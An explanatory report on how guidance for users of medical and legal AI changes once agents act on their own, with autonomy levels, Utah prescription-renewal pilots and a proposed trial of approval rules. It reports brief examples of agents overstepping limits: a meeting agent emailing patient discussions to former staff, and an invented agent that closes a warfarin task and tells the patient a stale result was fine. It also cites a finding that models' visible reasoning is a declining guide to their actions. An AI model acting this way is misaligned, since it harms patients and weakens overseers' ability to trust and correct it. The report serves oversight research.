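The EU's AI Act leaves the same gap for borrowers as for patients, because its duties for credit-scoring systems don't normally cover a general chatbot when someone asks it whether to take a loan.

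### Which instructions have support in more than one field

Most of the support below is indirect, because few trials tested the instruction itself. The debt trial counts as law.

| Instruction | Support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a tool that searches for sources." | Medicine and law | Standard retrieval reduced high-risk errors on radiology questions, and Vincent's users had fewer hallucinations than o1-preview's. |
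| "Check that the source supports the claim." | Medicine and law | Real but unsuitable sources are common in both fields. Nobody has shown that the instruction improves decisions. |
| "Don't mistake good writing for accuracy." | Medicine and law | Notes and legal memos improved more clearly than treatment outcomes or legal accuracy. |
| "Check that every citation exists." | Mainly law | Invented citations made up about half of the errors LawDistrict analyzed, but few of the bad references on rare diseases. |
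| "Say which error matters more." | Medicine | Tests of models without users. |
| "Form your own view first." | Neither, as a way to better decisions | Physicians did about as well in either order, and law students who started with AI did better on the next task. |
| "Find the fee or interest rate in the official document." | None | Reasoning from the five comparisons. |

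## Which instructions still work when the system can act

Whether an instruction written for chatbots also works for agents depends mainly on which actions a person must approve and what that person can see when deciding.

### Five levels, one prescription

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five autonomy levels for clinical systems, from providing information to managing treatment over time. The table applies them to renewing a prescription for a blood pressure drug.

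| Level | What the system does | What a person does before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Shows the current dose, recent readings and the date the tablets run out | Decides and writes the prescription |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends renewing the same dose for 90 days | Accepts or rejects the advice, then writes the prescription |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Fills in the prescription so that one click will send it | Checks this patient's case and approves or rejects it |
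| A3: bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal itself if the patient meets written conditions | Nothing for this patient |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure for months, ordering tests and changing doses as results come in | Nothing for this patient, and the plan itself may change |

Liu and Liu assign a level to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, not to a product. The same agent could be at A3 for renewing a prescription and at A1 for changing the dose.

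Two boundaries on this scale matter most for guidance. One, the action-enablement boundary, separates A1 from A2. A doctor who accepts advice at A1 still has to write the prescription, and may notice then that the dose looks wrong. At A2 the order is already prepared. Liu and Liu therefore require case-specific authorization, meaning a person's explicit, informed approval of this action for this patient before it takes effect.

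The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving each case at the time. Someone approved the conditions for acting in advance, but they couldn't account for later events, such as this patient fainting last week.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how August AI may cross this boundary. Licensed prescribers will at first review each refill before it reaches the patient, which is A2. In later phases they will review refills only afterward, which is A3 even if they review every one.

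Another company in Utah, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. Its system reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the software then handles that class on its own.

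A patient who hears that doctors review AI-written prescriptions doesn't know whether a doctor will see theirs in time. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) suggests asking whether a clinician reviews the treatment and how to reach one. A more precise question is "Does a clinician approve my prescription before the pharmacy gets it?"

A doctor can also approve drafts without properly checking them. Suppose a doctor gets 60 draft renewals a day and needs three minutes for each to open the latest readings and blood tests, which adds up to three hours. Spending ten seconds on each cuts that to ten minutes, but the approval is no longer informed, and the patient is no safer than at A3. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls having a human in the loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

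*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also uses a five-level scale, which grades agents by the user's role. At its level 4 the user still approves consequential actions, but at A4 nobody does. A guide should therefore specify who approves what instead of quoting a level number. The paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

Some systems are hard to place on Liu and Liu's scale. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes what dose of insulin to take, within targets and limits that clinicians set. No clinician has to approve each dose, which suggests A3. But the patient still has to inject the insulin, so the instructions could also count as advice. Liu and Liu acknowledge that independent researchers need to test whether people agree on the classifications.

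A higher level doesn't always mean more risk, either. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that asks an insurer to approve a treatment. The agent has to interpret clinical data, even though the task looks like office work, and a mistake reaches the insurer's system before anyone at the hospital sees it.

### Four assumptions behind the usual instructions

Instructions such as "check the answer" assume some or all of the following:

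1. A person reads the output before anything happens.
2. The error is visible in the text.
3. There is one decision at a time.
4. The user knows what information went in.

At A2, someone should read the draft before it goes out, but at A3 nobody does unless the case falls outside the written conditions. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety. A pharmacist may notice a wrong renewal an hour later, or it may go unnoticed until the patient feels ill a month later.

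Even a careful reader of the draft would miss many errors. Suppose it reads "lisinopril 10 mg, once daily, 90 tablets", exactly like the last prescription, but the agent relied on an old blood test. Last week's test showed high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse, and the reader couldn't tell that from the draft. Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised a similar concern when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. According to TechTarget, the board argued that renewals require reassessment, including checks for side effects and new drug interactions.

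Agents also make series of decisions, and a series can be dangerous even when each decision looks reasonable. Liu and Liu (2026) illustrate this in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* with an invented patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests. When a test is due while the patient is traveling, the agent postpones it, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and marks its task as complete. A doctor could defend each step. But closing the task may have deleted the only reminder, and nobody is responsible now for making sure the test happens.

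Finally, a chatbot's user can reread the prompt they typed, but an agent collects much of its own information. August AI's system compares each request with records from Surescripts, an American network for prescription data. If a hospital's recent change of dose is missing from those records, the patient may not know. Agents may also rely on text written by other software. Liu and Liu point out in their paper on recoverability that a single summary saved in a patient's record can influence later clinicians and agents.

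### What happens to each instruction

| Instruction | When a person confirms each action (A2) | When the system acts within limits (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Say which error matters more." | Survives | Survives, as a rule for when the agent must stop and ask |
| "Protect your data." | Survives, as a limit on what the agent can open | Survives in the same form |
| "Don't use it in an emergency." | Survives | Survives |
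| "Check the answer." | Becomes "check the action and its inputs" | Becomes "check what it did, as early as you can" |
| "Give it the relevant context." | Becomes "check what it found and add what is missing" | Becomes "report any change in your health before the next renewal" |
| "Form your own view first." | Becomes "decide before you open the draft" | Loses its object, because nobody considers the individual case |
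| "Ignore the confident tone." | Becomes "ignore how finished the draft looks" | Loses its object, because nobody reads the text in time |

Stating priorities becomes more important at A3, because no doctor will weigh the two errors in each case. The threshold formula for emergency referrals also works here. If a harmful renewal is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question to the doctor, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. But in the triage tests, models' probabilities were often poorly calibrated, and some models' decisions hardly changed when they were given a ratio. It is safer for a clinic to write its priorities as fixed conditions, such as "ask if the last blood test is missing or abnormal", and have ordinary software enforce them.

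Protecting data is still a valid aim, but the usual instruction to "leave out your name" doesn't work when an agent has to send a prescription for a specific patient. The user can still decide what the agent may open. To renew a prescription, the agent needs the medication list and recent test results, but not the patient's email or bank account.

The instruction "Check the answer" changes the most. For doctors at A2, a usable version is "Before you approve a renewal, open the newest blood pressure reading and blood test in the record. Don't rely on the values in the draft." In the earlier example, opening the blood test would reveal the high potassium.

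Patients at A3 can still check the package before they take anything. A guide could tell them, "Compare the name and strength with your old pack. If they differ, or if your health has changed since the last prescription, call the pharmacist before you take the first tablet." This could catch a wrong drug and some new health problems, but not an abnormal test result that the patient never saw.

Someone who uses a general-purpose agent to dispute a bill, complete a court form or move savings usually has no institution to set limits on the agent. They can tell it to stop before it sends, signs, pays for or cancels anything, which keeps those actions at A2. If the product has an approval setting, that is probably more dependable than an instruction in the prompt.

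Courts that require a person to verify citations and sign the filing already keep part of legal work at A2. An agent can draft the brief, but a lawyer breaks the rule by letting the agent file it unread. No trial appears to have tested any of these reworded instructions.

### Twenty steps and one reviewer

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Even for a simple renewal, it may have to identify the patient, read the medication list, find the latest results, check for interactions, calculate the quantity and choose the right pharmacy. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

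0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about a third of cases contain at least one error. The average number of errors per case is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4

The number that remains depends on the reviewer:

| Reviewer catches | Errors left per case | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 120 |
| 30% | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 280 |

A reviewer who catches 30% of a system's errors leaves more than twice as many as one who catches 70%. This matters because people may check less carefully as a system improves. If a new version cuts errors from 0.4 to 0.2 per case, but its reviewers catch 30% of them instead of 70%, then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 errors remain per case. Before the improvement, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 remained, which is slightly fewer.

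Reviewing only a sample catches far fewer individual errors. HealthDay describes the plan for Nolla Health, a third company in Utah, whose software prescribes acne treatments. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and those for the next 400 in weekly batches after release. From then on, the physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician who checks 10% of prescriptions and notices 70% of the errors in them would find only 7% of all errors.

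The spot checks could still reveal a recurring fault, but perhaps not quickly. Suppose the software writes 300 prescriptions a month and 2% of them have the same fault. A physician who reads 30 of them, and recognizes the fault 70% of the time, has about a one-in-three chance of noticing it in a given month:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)³⁰ ≈ 0.34

Nolla's chief executive argues that acne creams carry little risk, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That is a reasonable argument for light review of creams, but it wouldn't justify reviewing blood pressure drugs on the same schedule.

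### Errors that are not independent

The 67% figure depends on errors being independent, but the average of 0.4 errors per case doesn't. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of cases, those cases would go wrong at every step and the other 98% would have no errors. If no case had more than one error, only 60% would have none. With the same reliability per step, the share of fully correct cases can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

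Errors in real tasks probably cluster. If an agent opens the wrong patient's record at the start, most of what follows will be wrong too. The mistake may be hard to spot, because the dose, the test results and the summary will all agree with one another. A reviewer has to compare them with something outside the agent's work, such as the patient's date of birth.

On the other hand, the calculation treats every failed step as final. An agent may notice that a pharmacy's computer has rejected an order and try again. For both reasons, a clinic should test whole cases in its own workflow instead of multiplying success rates for single steps.

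Reviewers' mistakes aren't independent either. Suppose half of the 0.4 errors per case are visible in the draft, where reviewers catch all of them, and half are in the inputs, where they catch 40%. One reviewer still catches 70% overall, leaving 0.12 errors per case. If a second reviewer caught 70% of those, 0.036 would remain. But the remaining errors are all in the inputs, where the second reviewer also catches only 40%, so 0.072 remain, twice as many. Telling reviewers to open the inputs may therefore help more than adding another person who reads the same draft.

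The same fault can also affect many patients at once. Liu and Liu warn in the recoverability paper that incident reports may miss such patterns, and that comparing an agent with its own past performance can't reveal a fault it has had from the start. They recommend comparing the agent's patients with similar patients whose care is managed by people. They point out that separate monitoring software can fail along with the agent if both depend on the same infrastructure.

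### Limits that someone writes in advance

In their viewpoint on autonomy levels, Liu and Liu propose three main controls: a written scope of permitted actions, a safety case, and rules for reducing or suspending the system's authority.

They call the written scope an "automation scope of practice", by analogy with the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. For blood pressure renewals, it might look like this:

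| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew an existing prescription at the same dose for up to 90 days |
| Patients | Stable adults whose recent readings met the clinic's target |
| Forbidden | New drugs, dose changes, controlled substances |
| Stop and ask a clinician | Pregnancy, fainting, a missing or abnormal blood test, a new drug that may interact |
| Responsible person | A named physician |
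| End date | The next model update or six months, whichever comes first |

The permitted and forbidden actions resemble those in Utah's agreement with August AI, and the other entries are mostly illustrations.

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) explain how an institution could write such a scope. The institution divides the work into small tasks and assigns each to one of four tiers according to its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much it depends on a physician's judgment. It then decides who may act on the output and who must supervise. A task moves to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, or an error would be hard to reverse.

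In their example tiers, Pan and colleagues put treatment selection among the tasks that software should never carry out alone, although they expect institutions to adapt the examples. Yet Nolla's software will choose among eight acne medicines and, after the first 100 patients, send its choice to a pharmacy without prior review. The disagreement is partly about whether the possible harm from a cream is small enough to justify an exception.

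*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a safety case as a document that gives a reasoned, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. For the renewal agent, one claim might be "It does not renew lisinopril when the latest potassium result is high." A high score on a medical exam would be weak evidence for this claim. Putting abnormal results into test records in the clinic's own system and counting how often the agent stops would give better evidence. In the recoverability paper, Liu and Liu want developers to supply evidence about the model and health systems to maintain the safety case, because an agent's safety also depends on local staff and procedures.

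The third control takes authority away from the agent when conditions change. In the warfarin example, separate software would detect that the deadline for the blood test was close and that nobody had confirmed an appointment. It would then stop the agent from postponing the test again or changing the dose, but still let it contact the patient. A clinician would have to review the case and accept responsibility for it, not just acknowledge an alert. The agent would get its authority back only if a person explicitly restored it, and it could not change its own permissions.

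These are all proposals. Liu and Liu say that the examples in their viewpoint illustrate the classification and don't establish that any system is reliable or safe. In their recoverability paper, they add that nobody has tested the framework prospectively, and that the extra controls could cause needless interruptions or get clinicians into the habit of approving everything. The two Lius also co-wrote the paper with Pan, so the three papers don't independently support one another.

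In October 2026, the American Medical Association released a nonbinding framework that supports the same general direction. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework tells clinicians to define what an agent may do and under what oversight, and to demand stronger evidence where failure would do more harm.

### The case for more of the same guidance

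Some people may doubt that agents need a new kind of guidance. A doctor can check a draft prescription like any other advice, and doctors have long signed orders that someone else prepared. People also have the same weaknesses when they use an agent. A patient who forgets to tell a chatbot about fainting may also forget to tell an agent that renews prescriptions. Familiar instructions are easier to remember than new ones, and if a hospital writes a separate guide for each level, staff probably won't read them.

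Current practice gives this view some support. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes today's deployments as still substantially human-supervised, and Liu and Liu report that most medical agents in use do administrative work. The next agent many clinicians encounter will be at A2.

This argument is convincing for A0 and A1, and partly for A2. Even there, "check the answer" leads people to check the draft when the error may be in the inputs. At A3, repeating the instruction can't help, because nobody has an answer to check before the agent acts. The remaining useful advice is about what to do before and after the action, which current chatbot guides hardly cover.

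### The case against guiding users at all

The opposite objection is that user guidance is the wrong tool for agents. At A3, no user is present when the agent acts, so no one is there to follow an instruction to be careful. A software limit on the dose also applies every time, even when a reviewer is tired from reading 60 drafts a day. Kallur reports that the American Medical Association's framework assigns accountability partly by each participant's control and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, the developer and the institution that deploys an agent bear most of the responsibility for its actions.

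The *JAMA* essay mentioned earlier, on AI that does better without human correction, offers an even stronger argument. According to Medical Economics, the essay suggests that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. If that is right, teaching doctors to check an agent's work could eventually harm patients.

The essay's argument depends on the AI being consistently better at the whole task, including finding the right record and noticing that a test is missing. Better diagnoses from a complete vignette don't show that it is. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on medical agents still relies on benchmarks, simulations and old records, and that this research examines error recovery and clinician oversight less consistently than accuracy.

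Even a very good agent can't decide for people which actions to delegate, and someone has to take over when it stops. Liu and Liu argue in the recoverability paper that patients should be able to ask for human review, refuse certain kinds of action, and withdraw their permission later, all without going through the agent. Patients need instructions for doing these things. At home, the person using a general-purpose agent also decides what it may do.

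The objection is therefore strongest for approvals of individual actions, and researchers could test it there. They might give clinicians 60 draft renewals, some showing a wrong dose and others relying on an outdated test result. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, would be told to check the draft, and the other half would be told to open the newest results first. The researchers would compare how many errors of each kind the two groups caught early and late in the session. If both groups caught far fewer toward the end, the hospital should reduce the number of approvals or have software compare the dates, because rewording the instruction again probably wouldn't help.

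## What studies of medical agents have measured

Most studies of medical agents measured the quality of the agent's output, and in nearly all of them a person decided what happened next. No study appears to have randomly assigned different instructions or approval rules to the people who supervise an agent.

The table places five systems on Liu and Liu's scale. At A0 a system gives information, at A1 it gives advice, at A2 a person approves each of its actions, and at A3 it acts within limits. The assigned levels are judgments based on how each system worked.

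| System | Level | Design | Closest user instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries at Stanford | A1 | Before-and-after pilot in one hospital unit | "Check the draft before you use it." |
| Google's personal health agent | A0 or A1 | Comparison with Gemini | "Check the answer." |
| Breast cancer treatment plans | A1 | Test on 72 past cases, without users | "Use a tool that searches for sources." |
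| Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah | A2, with A3 planned | Company physicians' reviews over five months | "Check the action and its inputs." |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions in Utah | A2, then A3 | Pilot that began in October 2026 | "Ask whether a clinician reviews the treatment." |

### Discharge summaries at Stanford

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. Writing it can take 15–30 minutes, according to Stanford University (2026). *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* reports a pilot of MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafted these summaries with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from August to October 2025. Every night it emailed new drafts to the 11 physicians on a hospital unit, who could use, edit or ignore them.

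The agent in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the other notes in order, adding important information from each and tagging every new statement with its source note. Finally, it looks for claims that the notes don't support.

Physicians used the agent's text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They rated 100 unedited drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88 and thought one was likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent investigators reviewed that draft and concluded that it posed no risk, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

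The 88% figure may be too high, because physicians rated 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't. Of the 100 rated drafts, physicians had used 88. If 80 of those 88 were harmless but only 8 of the 12 unused drafts were, the total would still be 88 out of 100, but the estimate for all 384 discharges would be about 80%. Finding no severe harm in 100 drafts is also compatible with a true rate as high as 3%.

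The omissions matter most for guidance because source tags help a reader check statements in the draft but don't reveal what is missing. According to the study, as quoted by TechTarget, physicians could identify the omissions during review. But the study counted only omissions that physicians reported, so it can't show how many they overlooked.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found a similar pattern in 147 comments from 10 physicians about another summary tool. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. A better instruction than "check the draft" might be "Before you read it, list the diagnoses, drug changes and unfinished tests the next doctor needs to know about. Then look for each one", though nobody appears to have tested this.

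The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The pilot had no comparison group, and only ten physicians completed both surveys, so other changes could explain some of the drop. *MedAgentBrief development and prospective real-world evaluation of an LLM-based hospital course summarizer* reports no significant change in their cognitive load. According to epocrates, the team warns that any benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients.

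Physicians also overestimated how much time they saved. Nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, but in the software logs, a summary typically took only 10.7 minutes to begin with. That fell to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The logs may not include all the time physicians spend reading notes.

### Google's personal health agent

*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Google's agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. An agent can improve on an earlier model and still make too many mistakes for someone to rely on it alone.

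If the gaps occur independently, a person who reads one summary a week has about an even chance of encountering at least one gap within a month.

A gap matters more if it is a missed emergency than if it is a missing reminder. The rate of gaps supports telling people to check the summaries, but it doesn't show that they would notice the gaps.

### Breast cancer treatment plans

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task. The 72 cases came from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, with 18 at each of the four stages of the disease. Each system read a case summary and recommended drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests.

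The study compared seven designs. The simplest was a single model without tools. In the most elaborate, a main agent created helper agents that searched the web and the medical literature, and another agent checked the facts in the resulting plan.

A language model that could see what the patients' doctors had decided wrote 1,147 scoring criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A plan's score was the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. For example, suppose a case has three desirable recommendations worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a harmful one worth −8. A plan that includes the first two and the harmful one scores

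(10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.4

The best score was 0.594, from Claude Opus 4.8 with the most elaborate design. The score reflects both missing and harmful advice, and it partly measures agreement with the doctors at one clinic, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the model's recommendations were right. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models the team tested, also wrote the criteria, which may have helped its score.

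Searching improved some models' scores but lowered those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Advice to use a tool that searches for sources is therefore less dependable for treatment planning than the radiology and legal results alone suggest. Almeida and colleagues point out that a model also has to search at the right time, evaluate what it finds and apply it to the patient.

An oncologist then checked every claim in ten plans by Gemini 3.5 Flash with the most elaborate design, and found 75 errors:

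| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

These errors remained after the fact-checking agent had reviewed the plans. A doctor who checked only that each source existed would have caught 2 of the 14 errors involving sources.

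Checking took the oncologist an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per plan. At that rate, checking five patients' plans would take a full working day, so "check every claim" isn't a realistic instruction. Doctors could first check the recommendations that differ from their own plan, but they would then miss the errors they share with the agent. Newer models tended to score higher in this test, so the error counts will probably soon be out of date.

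### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's pilot is the closest thing to a study of an acting system with published results. It began in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months, when a physician reviewed every decision. At those rates, 1,000 requests would turn out as follows:

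| System's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Pass to a physician (280) | Right to pass it on | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The higher figure is biased in the system's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

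Both physicians also based their judgment on the information the system had gathered. If a recent blood test was missing, they might have approved a renewal they would have rejected with the full record. The results are therefore better evidence that the system reasons well from the information it gathers than that it gathers the right information.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the number of cases was small. The state has since begun an independent review. In October, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* also reported partnerships with outside evaluators.

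How reviewers count agreement could decide when the checks end. Holland & Knight reports that Nolla's system must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops" (patients who must not get the drug) before Nolla can reduce review of its acne prescriptions. Doctronic would fail a 95% test with its first figure and pass with its second. The hard-stop rule is also weaker than it sounds, because if only 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients are hard stops and the system catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

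Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals, since physicians thought some of its referrals were too cautious. Eliminating the 87 unnecessary referrals might also lead the system to approve some of the 193 renewals that physicians thought it was right to refer, so the company should count both kinds of referral before and after any change.

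### What protects patients in the pilot

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. Physicians still approved every renewal, so the absence of incidents doesn't show that the system would be safe without their review. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

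The main dispute is about the patient information Doctronic relies on. It uses pharmacy dispensing records, which don't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure readings or a recent pregnancy. In May, the office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or have a free video visit, and ask anyone who declines both to give a reason.

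The memo gives a reasonable argument for this. Ordinary renewals often involve little information too. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing history, and clinicians who cover for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with limited review. An estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude many of them. But the memo also acknowledges that a full record matters most for long-term conditions, which are the conditions Doctronic treats.

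The memo's other argument is weaker. The memo says the full record would add little safety because the list of drugs excludes those that require routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes requiring recent test results before renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, all three of which were on the list. HealthDay reports that the state later dropped two drugs.

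The memo also proposes screening questions that patients can use as a guide. Before each refill of a blood thinner, Doctronic would have to ask about unusual bruising or bleeding, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients could follow the instruction "Tell a clinician about any of these before you take another refill" at any level of agent autonomy, because it doesn't require them to check the agent's work.

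Doctors' groups have objected to how the state supervises the pilot. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists on the oversight board is a doctor. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards. The state has since formed a working group with its medical licensing board. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the prescription reviews in the Nolla pilot.

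Patients still can't easily tell which checks apply to them. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says physicians will review the system's output for the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review describes 250 renewals in each drug class. For the second phase, Healthesystems describes later review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. The disclosures listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) cover the use of AI, data sharing and how to complain, but not whether a physician will approve the renewal first, so patients have to ask.

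They may also want to know who is liable. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals.

### Agents in hospitals, approved and unapproved

Hospitals are starting to use agents for coordination and office work. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review primary care providers' patient panels, and that Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology to schedule appointments and connect patients to clinical trials. Agents can also contact people outside the hospital. *AI agents in clinical practice* gives the example of an agent that looks up clinics' contact details, calls the clinics and checks the user's calendar.

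*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the best available figures on adoption, from a survey of 250 health security and AI officials. The survey found that 28% of organizations already use agents and another 44% are testing them. Seventy-two percent of the officials said that people deploy AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department, which doesn't mean that 72% of agents are unauthorized. The survey was for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security.

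In 2024, an Otter meeting agent joined a physicians' meeting at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. Advice to check the answer could not have prevented this, because the agent sent the summary before anyone had read it. It would be more useful to tell staff not to connect an agent to a work calendar, inbox or patient record without approval, and to tell whoever runs the meeting to remove unknown participants before discussing a patient.

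Hospitals can limit the damage when people forget. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving an agent access only for a specific task and a limited time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does, so supervisors should check the agent's actions in the hospital's own logs as well as its explanation.

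### How little of the evidence comes from care

Researchers know less about medical agents than the number of studies suggests. The review by Fan and colleagues included 557 studies from January 2022 to July 2026 but found little testing outside benchmarks, simulations and old records. Even the highest of its five levels of validation, prospective tests in working clinics, includes silent deployment, in which a system runs in a hospital without affecting care.

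The count also depends on how an agent is defined. An earlier review with a narrower definition found only seven eligible healthcare studies, most of them exploratory. Ardic (November 2026) likewise concluded that prospective evaluation in routine practice is still relatively limited.

The Utah office argues that a supervised pilot is the way to get the missing evidence, and that delay is harmful because many people don't take their medication. Its memo cites an estimate that this causes 125,000 American deaths a year. But the estimate covers every reason for missed medication, including price, and nobody has shown that Doctronic's renewals help people take their drugs. The argument supports running the pilot if it is designed to test whether they do.

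### A trial of approval rules

The missing study would randomize both the approval rule and the reviewer's instruction for one agent with a narrow task, such as renewing blood pressure prescriptions.

| | "Check the draft." | "Open the newest blood pressure reading and blood test first." |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy gets it (A2) | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| The agent sends it within written limits, and a physician reviews it the next day (A3) | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |

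A fifth arm, in which clinic staff renew prescriptions without the agent, would show how it compares with ordinary care.

Researchers could randomly assign an approval rule to each request, but they would have to assign the instructions by physician, as the Kenyan trial assigned its tool by officer.

The main outcome should be the share of requests that end with a patient receiving an inappropriate renewal. Independent physicians would judge this from the full medical record without knowing the arm. The researchers should also measure:

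- how long a wrong renewal goes unnoticed
- how many days patients spend without their medicine
- how many requests the agent passes on unnecessarily
- how much time physicians spend on each review

Researchers could measure how many errors physicians catch by adding fictitious patients to the queue of prescription renewals. Some would have errors visible in the draft, and others would have errors hidden in the inputs. Software would stop the fictitious renewals from reaching a pharmacy.

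Suppose 3% of renewals are inappropriate with prior approval, and researchers want to detect a rise to 4.5% without it. The formula used for the Kenyan trial gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.045 × 0.955) ÷ 0.015² ≈ 2,500

requests for each approval rule, or 5,000 in total, before allowing for similar decisions by the same physician. The fifth arm would add about 2,500. That is feasible, since the Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Comparing the instructions would also require a large number of physicians. Hospital admissions and deaths would probably still be too rare to compare.

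Utah already plans to end prior approval for everyone in the later phases of its pilots, which weakens the possible objection that a trial would give patients less protection for the sake of research. A simple comparison between phases would be hard to interpret, because the software and the list of drugs may change at the same time. Randomly choosing which requests lose prior approval first would avoid this problem, and an independent committee could stop the A3 arms if too many errors reached patients.

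If next-day review lets through no more inappropriate renewals than prior approval, hospitals could stop asking physicians to approve each renewal and have them spend that time on the cases the agent passes to them. The guide should instruct physicians to open the test results first if doing so helps them catch more of the hidden errors.
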